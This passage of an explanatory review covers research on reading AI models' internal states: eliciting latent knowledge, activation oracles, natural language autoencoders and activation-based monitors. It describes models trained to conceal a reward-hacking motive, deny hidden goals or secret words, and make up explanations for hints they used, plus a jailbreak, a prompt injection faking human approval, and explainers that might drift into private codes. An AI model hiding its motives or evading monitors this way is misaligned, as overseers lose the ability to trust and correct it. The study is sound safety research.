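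Penalising computation time is more promising, because a simulator has to reason through the human model afresh for every question, while a translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The breaker can again make the predictor huge. If the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on a great many of them, even looking up the answer is slow. But the breaker also needs reasoning through the human model to stay easy on every training case. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a well-chosen set of hard cases on which translation would be faster than simulation, and they leave this open for further research.

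They also consider penalising a reporter for waiting too long before it answers. The predictor computes that the robber takes the diamond before it computes the final frames of video, so a translator can answer early, while a simulator must wait until the predictor has computed what the camera will show. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict the human's belief will therefore answer sooner than the honest one and be penalised less.

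These counterexamples show that a strategy would fail for some possible predictors and robbers, but they give little indication of how often real networks would resemble these cases. Christiano and colleagues concede that their reply to one further strategy, penalising answers that are inconsistent across different inputs, is "very far from watertight".

### The prize

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes for proposals that overcame every counterexample it had listed by then. It then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

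One prize-winning idea is to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's activations barely move. The penalty is meant to catch the human simulator, which switches from "no" to "yes" between the fifth and sixth attempts although the world has hardly changed. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change abruptly.

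Another approach is to train the reporter on judgements from a series of better and better judges, in the hope that it will extrapolate to a perfect one. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a very good judge who can still be fooled. To prevent this, developers could label each training example with the quality of its judge, so that the reporter has to learn how judgements vary with quality. ARC objects that such a reporter would probably learn how the training data was produced. If the data came from judges of quality 1 to 5, a request for a judgement of quality 100 would match nothing in that process, so the reporter could give any answer.

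*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives this idea for language models. The method varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model which quality applies. The aim is to elicit the deployed model's latent knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator. ARC's objection applies directly, because no training example can come from the ideal evaluator.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into mathematics. They begin by separating truth from honesty. Let Y be the variable that a question asks about. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

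P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible answer ŷ, where P is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. If a weather model puts the chance of sunshine at 70%, "sunny" is its honest answer even on a day that turns out cloudy. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information the two notions coincide, which is why rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty.

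Their general name for the human simulator is the *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator thinks most likely. They prove two results about it for agents that are "robustly capable", meaning they choose the best available policy however the environment shifts.

The first result covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code and always misses one kind of bug, which occurs in 20 of them. An honest agent that understands the code matches 980 of the labels, while an agent that has learned the engineer's habits matches all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such a setting every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator.

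The second assumes perfect evaluation during training. Correct labels alone still can't guarantee honesty. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training set, and the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, the method may produce the evaluation simulator.

The second theorem gives no probability, so honest agents could still be the usual outcome. It also covers only methods that choose between agents by their behaviour. Penalties on complexity, computation time or the use of particular activations depend on more than behaviour, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. The case against them still rests on ARC's informal counterexamples. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent share one set of variables, which removes the translation problem that worried Christiano. This makes the task easier, so it doesn't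 weaken a negative result.

### Tests on language models

Experiments on easier problems are more hopeful. In 2023 EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow a consistent but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob stands in for a fallible judge whom the model has learned to imitate. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple probes could recover the correct answers from such models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. So a model can imitate a bad judge while its activations still contain the right answer in a form that probes can read. However, the experimenters had trained the models to imitate Bob and knew the right answers, which people don't know in the sixth attempt on the vault.

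*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether models state what they believe. It infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then measures how much predictive power remains when using only the probability the model states when asked directly. For the best models, that one answer retains over 90% of the predictive power, while for weaker models it retains much less. This is good evidence that capable models' reports match the rest of their behaviour. But the inferred belief also comes from behaviour, so a model that both spoke and acted on what a person would believe could pass this test.

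### Asking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center itself soon moved to a method that needs no reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and finding an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts a steady image of a diamond. Normally the reason is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames, the predicted image is the same but that explanation no longer holds, and the overseer can raise an alarm.

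This overseer never learns to produce answers that people would approve, so it has no incentive to simulate a person. It still relies on people to assemble a set of cases free of tampering. It also needs a precise notion of "explanation", which ARC did not have, and a way to find explanations for large networks, which ARC thought might be impossible.

Progress since then has been slow. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher speaking for himself writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without relying on samples. He doubts that even complete access to a finished network would be enough in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its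 code reveals no more than running it would, and if weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms.

None of ARC's researchers claims to have solved ELK. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues wrote that none of their strategies for matching the predictor's concepts to human ones worked in the worst case, though Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The riskier of ARC's two main bets is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

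## Language models trained to explain another model's activations

The Alignment Research Center was looking for a reporter that would be honest even in the worst case. Other researchers have pursued a less demanding goal, training explainer models on ordinary networks and measuring how often the explanations are right. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt defined the basic task in 2024 and called it *LatentQA*, meaning question-answering about a model's latent (internal) state. In their data, a hidden instruction tells the target model to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate. A second model receives the target's activations and learns to answer questions such as what tone the assistant is using, with the instruction determining the correct answers.

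In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on much more varied material, hoping the models would answer questions unlike any in their training. The researchers call a model trained this way an *activation oracle*.

### One activation, from target to answer

One test uses the game Taboo, in which a player gives clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The targets are 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to play the game and keep its word secret.

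1. The experimenter asks the target for the word, and it declines. The experimenter records the target's activations halfway through its layers, which gives one vector v, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token.
2. The oracle receives a text prompt containing the layer number, one question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and a question about the secret word.
3. Early in the oracle's own computation, just after its second layer, a program adds each vector to the oracle's activation h at the matching placeholder:

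h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

4. The remaining layers process the altered activations like any others, and the oracle writes its answer, ideally "moon".

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the program shrinks a v of (0, 20) to (0, 5) and adds it to h to get (3, 9). Without this step, activations from some layers would overwhelm the oracle and others would barely affect it.

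The oracle is a copy of the target with an adapter. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text ("Is this sentiment positive?"), and requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. The last kind needs no labels because the text itself contains the answer.

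### Explaining without questions

Supervised training of this sort works only where researchers already know what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a round trip. Their work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses two copies of the target. The *verbalizer* takes a single activation and describes it in a few short passages. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

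L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. If h encodes "moon" and the description leaves it out, the reconstructor has less to work with and the verbalizer earns a lower reward.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. If the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

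This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This fine-tuning alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early runs that skipped it, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

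*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits how much information about the activation reaches the explainer. An *encoder* holds 32,768 directions in activation space, which serve as concepts. For each token, it keeps only the 16 that the activation expresses most strongly. A *decoder*, a copy of the target model with an adapter, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to a particular answer.

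Huang and colleagues at the research group Transluce first trained both the encoder and the decoder on web text cut into stretches of 16 tokens. The target processed two consecutive stretches, the encoder compressed the activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target assumed about its user, such as the user's occupation. The dataset's creators had checked these assumptions by asking the target several questions and keeping only the dialogues in which its answers agreed.

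### What the explainers share with their target

| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Predictive concept decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Activations and a question | One activation | 16 concepts per token and a question |
| Starting weights | Copy of the target | Two copies, one cut off at the layer it reconstructs | Copy of the target, plus an encoder with random weights |
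| Part that training changes | Adapter | Both copies | Encoder and adapter, later the adapter alone |
| Source of the training text | Outside datasets | About 95% general text, the rest from earlier Claude models | Web text, then dialogues checked against the target's answers |

None of these explainers is trained separately in the sense used here, because each contains at least one copy of the target. The activations in the training data also come from the target, even when the text does not. The concept decoder's encoder is the only major part trained from scratch, and it can select concepts but not explain them.

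Sharing the target's errors does less harm in a decoder than in a second judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues asked their decoder, which starts as a copy of that model, what the target was considering besides numbers. It mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake. The decoder's weights presumably contain the same confusion, but reporting on the mistake didn't require it to compare the numbers correctly.

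Blind spots are more worrying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other tools can detect it. A copy of that model could have the same difficulty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when its target would not, because its reward depends on how fully it describes the activation. But it would get the same reward for using a private code that only the reconstructor could decode. To check for this, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. They still expect that enough further training would produce such a code.

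### Finding changes made to a target

The Taboo experiment also tests whether an explainer can find something its training never covered. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle only on the original Gemma model, then applied it to the 20 altered versions. It named the secret word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a second task, Llama models followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best of those earlier methods.

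In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then recorded a model's activations while it read only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, an untrained copy of the target got about 5% right and the oracle about 14%. The fine-tuned models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so most of what they had learned either was not in those activations or was missed by the oracle.

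For another audit, the researchers fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt. An auditing agent could typically use the oracle's answers to name the kind of advice, but did not generally recognise that the model was misaligned. An existing method that needs tuning for each task did equally well.

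Fine-tuned target models may be unusually easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by making 90% of the Taboo training data ordinary conversation.

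Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, ran a Taboo test in which some of the targets had no such dilution. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version, as well as one on the original model. One might expect the oracle trained on a particular target to know it best. For targets that gave helpful clues and had trained on nothing but Taboo, the results were the reverse:

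| The oracle's training activations came from | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still find the hidden word inside the oracles that failed to name it, and Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to the stage at which the oracle turns its internal state into an answer. The oracle probably learned to disregard the word because it was in the background of every training example, whatever the question. The gap was smaller for targets trained to refuse all requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

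In this case, an overseer does better with an explainer trained on the target before a suspicious change than with one matched more closely to the current target, because the earlier explainer has had no chance to learn that the change is normal. The comparison between 94% and 21% is less informative because the two experiments used different models, prompts and amounts of ordinary conversation.

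### Auditing a model that conceals its motive

By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their explainer from the altered model itself. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

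The auditor was another Claude model with various tools. To win, it had to establish that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the target's training data. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

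The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, which had learned to conceal its motive, yet the verbalizer still sometimes described that motive plainly. This is modest evidence that a verbalizer doesn't necessarily inherit its target's secrecy. However, the target had learned to hide its motive from users and had not been trained to hide it from anything that read its activations.

The choice of layer also helped. The autoencoder read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where previous researchers had located a feature for reward-model bias. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

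Huang and colleagues tested their decoder on behaviour that the target model, Llama, misreports. They asked Llama for the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers, which it could not give unaided, and included each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, and it did best when the experimenters removed its limit of 16 concepts and let it read the full activations. An explainer trained without any such limit did almost as well, so the concepts did not account for the decoder's success.

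Other tests used *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving information it would normally withhold. One jailbreak framed a dangerous request as part of a dream. The decoder recognised what the target was about to do in 50% of these cases, and no other method reached 30%. On a different jailbreak, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's performance.

### Hard to use, and why

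In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe trying activation oracles on a range of safety tasks. The oracles showed some signal on tasks close to their training but were of little use on the safety tasks, and the researchers found it hard to tell how well they were working. The researchers' complaints included vagueness and *confabulation*, in which the oracle invents details that the activations do not support.

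*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) accepts much of this but argues that some of the poor results came from how the oracles were scored and used. Its co-authors include Nanda and Karvonen, so it is more a continuation by some of the same people than a rebuttal.

One of the disappointing results was near-chance accuracy at detecting flattery. Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle answered "No" to most yes-or-no questions, whatever the correct answer was. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 30% when the target is flattering someone and 10% otherwise. It then answers "No" every time and gets half of a balanced test right, even though its probabilities separate the cases perfectly. On a flattery task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83.

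They also found that the oracle did better when given more activations. On questions about why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50.

The rest of their reply describes a better training recipe. Another language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, which the oracle has to answer from activations recorded during the first. This method, together with other changes such as reading five layers instead of one, raised the score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. A combined measure of freedom from confabulation rose from about 69% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability marginal and report that oracles still confabulate often. Oracles they trained for narrow tasks could match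 simple probes but never clearly beat them.

The new recipe also makes the oracle more dependent on its target, because it trains the oracle on the target's own reasoning. Bersia and Gaintseva's result suggests that an oracle trained this way might learn to ignore whatever is always present in that reasoning. Bauer and colleagues did not set out to test this.

Size is another practical concern, because an explainer that starts as a copy of its target is just as large. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one high-end processor to train an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), and 90 hours on a faster one for a model with 70 billion. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce extended the approach to much larger models in *Scaling activation oracles to trillion-parameter models*, an August 2026 report that *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites. Natural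 language autoencoders need more computation. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and the trained verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Anthropic considers this too slow for checking every token of a long transcript.

### Telling a reading from a guess

An explainer is a fluent language model, so it can produce a plausible answer without using the activation. A question makes this easier by hinting at what to say. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering oracles, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Verbalizers that receive no question also confabulate. One claimed that a text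 about Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle, which the text never named.

The most direct way to check whether an oracle uses the activations is to keep the question and change the activations. Suppose an oracle identifies a user's occupation correctly in 60% of conversations, but still gets 45% right when it receives activations from someone else's conversation. Most of its success then comes from guessing common occupations, and the activations account for only 15 percentage points. Bauer and colleagues run a stricter version that places the same words in two different contexts, so that "he left the bank" might follow a passage about fishing or one about a robbery. They then check whether the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way, which they won't if the oracle only recovers the words themselves.

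Repeating the question takes less work but gives weaker evidence. On a Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Checking the answers showed that agreement was a good sign on this task. On a question about a model's motives, the oracle could repeat the same guess ten times. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the oracle's stated confidence was close to useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, and that making it choose between fixed options or resampling its answers gave much better estimates of confidence.

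A natural language autoencoder's explanations can also be tested by editing them, because the reconstructor can turn the edited text back into an activation. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and converted both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's computation. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. Such control would be unlikely if the description had nothing to do with the model's plan.

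They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the test can't show whether any single claim is true.

Predictive concept decoders offer a different kind of evidence because a person can inspect the concepts behind an answer. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as corroboration, but it is weaker than it looks because the same description lists full stops first and also covers references to future events. A request for bomb-making instructions is also likely to activate legal concepts whatever the reason for refusing. The evidence about dates in the decimal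 example is more convincing because suppressing the relevant neurons changed the answer.

Some claims have no ground truth to check against, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion in the explanations for 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark, but for under 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the suspicion. Explanations mentioned testing less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more often when they artificially strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. The explanations therefore track something related to the suspicion, but the 26% figure does not measure how strongly the model holds it.

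Passing all these checks would show that an explanation depends on the activations, but the activations also encode the target's input text. An explainer can recover that text and base its explanation on it, a shortcut known as *text inversion*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track their explainers' progress.

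## Whether access to the original computation improves a monitor

An explainer that relies on text inversion provides no information that a monitor couldn't get from the transcript. This matters for independence because developers can give a transcript to any overseer, including a person or an unrelated model, but reading activations requires running the target's own weights.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states a limit on what activations can add. For a network with fixed weights, the text O that it has processed so far determines its activations A, so A = f(O). It follows that

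I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that A gives no further information about any fact Y to someone who already has O. Suppose a calculator shows "17 × 23" on its screen and holds 391 in its memory. Anyone who can multiply could work out what is in the memory from the screen. Choosing tokens at random makes no difference, because the chosen tokens become part of the text.

The limit applies to an overseer that can compute f, which requires the weights, and that can draw every possible conclusion from the text. For a real monitor, reading 391 may be much easier than working it out, and only experiments can show how much easier.

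### The same conversation, computed differently

Oldfield and colleagues kept the target and the monitor's design the same and varied the computation that the monitor reads. The monitor has to say whether outside pressure changed the target's answer. The target answers each question twice, once plainly and once with an intervention that pushes it towards a particular answer q\*. If its plain answer is q₀ and its answer under pressure is q, the label is

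y = 1 if q₀ ≠ q\* and q = q\*, and y = 0 otherwise

The researchers keep only the cases in which the target gave the answer it was pushed towards. The monitor has to work out whether the target would have given that answer without the pressure.

In one task, the target reads a forum post whose author asks whether they behaved badly, and it answers A if the author is in the wrong or B if not. The intervention adds a hint that the user favors one answer. Suppose the user thinks the author is in the wrong and the target answers A. The label is 0 if the target also answers A without the hint, and 1, meaning it was sycophantic, if it answers B without the hint. The conversation with the hint could look the same in both cases.

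In the other task, the target is a coding agent that retrieves a proposed software change and decides whether to accept it. The retrieved data contains an injected note claiming that a human has already approved the change and telling the target to accept it. The monitor predicts whether the target would have rejected the change without the note.

The targets were Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. All four answered with a single token and no written reasoning. The code-review results cover only the two smaller models, because the larger ones either accepted or rejected almost everything.

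As a model processes a conversation, it stores some intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache*, which it uses when processing later tokens. The monitor is the target model with a very small (rank-1) adapter that switches on only after the conversation ends. It reads the cache and answers a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" To check that such a monitor can read information that isn't in the text, Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to the target's activations, with either a plus or minus sign. The monitors learned to report the sign.

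The researchers then trained further monitors on three altered versions of each conversation:

- Paraphrased: another model rewords the forum post but keeps its meaning. In the code-review task, the instructions and the format of the retrieved data change, while the code stays the same.
- Serialized: the messages keep their exact wording, but the whole exchange goes into one user message, with tags marking who wrote what.
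- System-prompted: the wording and the turns stay the same, but a new instruction at the start says that the conversation is a replay of an earlier one.

Each version keeps the content but loses the original computation. A token's activations depend on everything before it, so a new instruction at the start changes the activations for the rest of the conversation. Every monitor still had to predict what happened in the original run.

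The AUROCs on the sycophancy task, averaged over five training runs, were:

| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialized version | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted version | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased version | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Logit margin alone | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
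| Target's own answer, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Monitors without access to the original computation did almost as well as those with it, provided they had the original wording. The gain from access over the best control ranged from 0.004 for Gemma-4-12B, which could be chance, to 0.014 for Qwen3-32B, or 14 more pairs ranked correctly in every 1,000.

The gain looks larger as a share of the best control's errors. For Qwen3-14B, a monitor with access to the original computation made about a fifth fewer ranking mistakes than that control. Access also improved yes-or-no decisions, raising the F1 score for Qwen3-32B from 0.82 to 0.86. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changed answers caught.

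The paraphrased version did much worse, but that is a poor measure of how much access to the original computation helps. Rewording a post changed the target's plain answer in 13% to 17% of the test cases, so in those cases the monitor reading the paraphrase was judging a run with a different correct label. A transcript monitor with the exact words would not have this problem.

The *logit margin* is the log-probability the target gave to the other answer minus the log-probability it gave to the one it chose. If it gave the hinted answer 55% and the alternative 45%, the margin is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2. At 99% and 1%, it is about −4.6. A margin near zero suggests that the hint may have changed the answer. Used alone, the margin did well on sycophancy but was unreliable on code review, where it scored 0.56 for Qwen3-14B and 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B. Monitors with the original computation scored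 0.94 and 0.80 on that task, each about 0.01 above the best control.

The "original" computation in these experiments was itself a reconstruction. Oldfield and colleagues recorded each conversation, then replayed the exact tokens through the same model to rebuild its cache. Monitors trained on caches from live runs performed almost identically, as we would expect from Gao's limit, since the text and the weights together determine the activations.

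### Cases where a rewording changes the answer

The original computation seems to matter more than it does on average for posts whose label changed when they were reworded. The dataset includes only posts where the target followed the hint in both wordings, so a different label means that the target's plain answer changed. For example, the target might call an author wrong in one telling of a story and not wrong in another. Even an overseer that understood the story perfectly could not tell from its meaning which answer the target would give.

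Every monitor did worse on these cases, even when given the original wording. The logit margin scored much lower than on the other cases, by up to 0.275. The monitors trained on the original computation had the highest average score for all four models, often by a fairly large amount.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found a similar pattern between different models in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded and failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe trained to predict Llama's successes could also predict Qwen's fairly well.

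Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a probe on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over a probe on the other model for factual questions, and none for mathematics. This selection handicaps the probe on the other model, because whatever it has learned about that model's success now leads it to wrong predictions. But the handicap can't be the whole explanation, since the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that the factual advantage comes from memory retrieval, which differs from model to model.

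A separate model can predict its target well partly because the two succeed and fail on the same questions. This is awkward for oversight because it also makes the model's errors less independent of the target's.

Oldfield and colleagues also checked whether their gain came only from detecting the target giving in to a hint. They trained monitors for Qwen3-14B on runs without a hint, then showed the monitors the hint and asked whether it would have changed the answer. Access to the original computation helped here too. The run seems to contain some information about how easily the target could be swayed, though the researchers do not claim to know what that information is.

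### Overseers that read only the text

All the monitors in that experiment, including the controls, ran on the target's own weights. The small gain therefore measures the value of access to one particular run, and doesn't show how well an overseer without those weights would do.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared explainers, which read a model's activations, with models that read only the input text. The questions covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. An explainer trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and Llama got the same score from the text. For Ministral-8B, the explainer got 61% and the text reader 68%. In a further test, a model rebuilt the input text from Llama's activations, and an ordinary Llama answered from the rebuilt text.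 It did at least as well as the explainer on four of the six types of question.

These questions are easy to answer from general knowledge, so Li and colleagues also trained a target on facts about invented people with invented tastes. Explainers that had not learned those facts scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then reversed the arrangement, teaching the facts to the explainer but not to the target. The explainer trained on LatentQA still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the answers could not have been in the target's activations. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for some of these correct answers, but it is unlikely to account for 45%.

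An explainer built from a copy of its target is at particular risk of answering from its own memory instead of reading the target's. Both models have the same knowledge, so an answer from memory looks exactly like a successful reading. The explainer then appears accurate because it is not independent of the target.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system runs a target model on mostly real user prompts, picks out odd responses, and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it wrongly treated max as the top of the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters a and b, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

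Each such experiment supplies a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by 15 or less. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

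None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the tools, and its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder. Some of the researchers had helped build two of the tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

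This is partly because the tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. Another model checked the autoencoder's output on 479 true claims and found that it explicitly stated the cause in three. The autoencoder also made Opus more inclined to think an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

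The researchers also revisited four published case studies that used natural language autoencoders, including the planned rhyme about the rabbit. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In at least 60% of attempts, the models named the reported cause within three guesses. The autoencoders' explanations may still have been correct, but an auditor could have thought of them without reading any activations.

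The contrast with the auditing successes in the previous section probably arises because a secret word learned in fine-tuning appears nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually there for any reader to see. Karvonen and colleagues could only test causes that a change to the prompt can reveal, and they leave open whether better tools would find the missing connections in the activations.

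The researchers also tested whether models have privileged access that helps them predict their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned, from the same examples, to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. Earlier experiments with the same pair had found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test with planted hints, and the researchers are unsure why the results differ.

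### How much independence the gain is worth

Some questions can't be settled from a transcript alone, however capable the overseer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one is lying. Their probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. This doesn't contradict Gao's result, which assumes that the weights are known and fixed. Here the weights differ, and an overseer can't tell from the transcript which model produced it.

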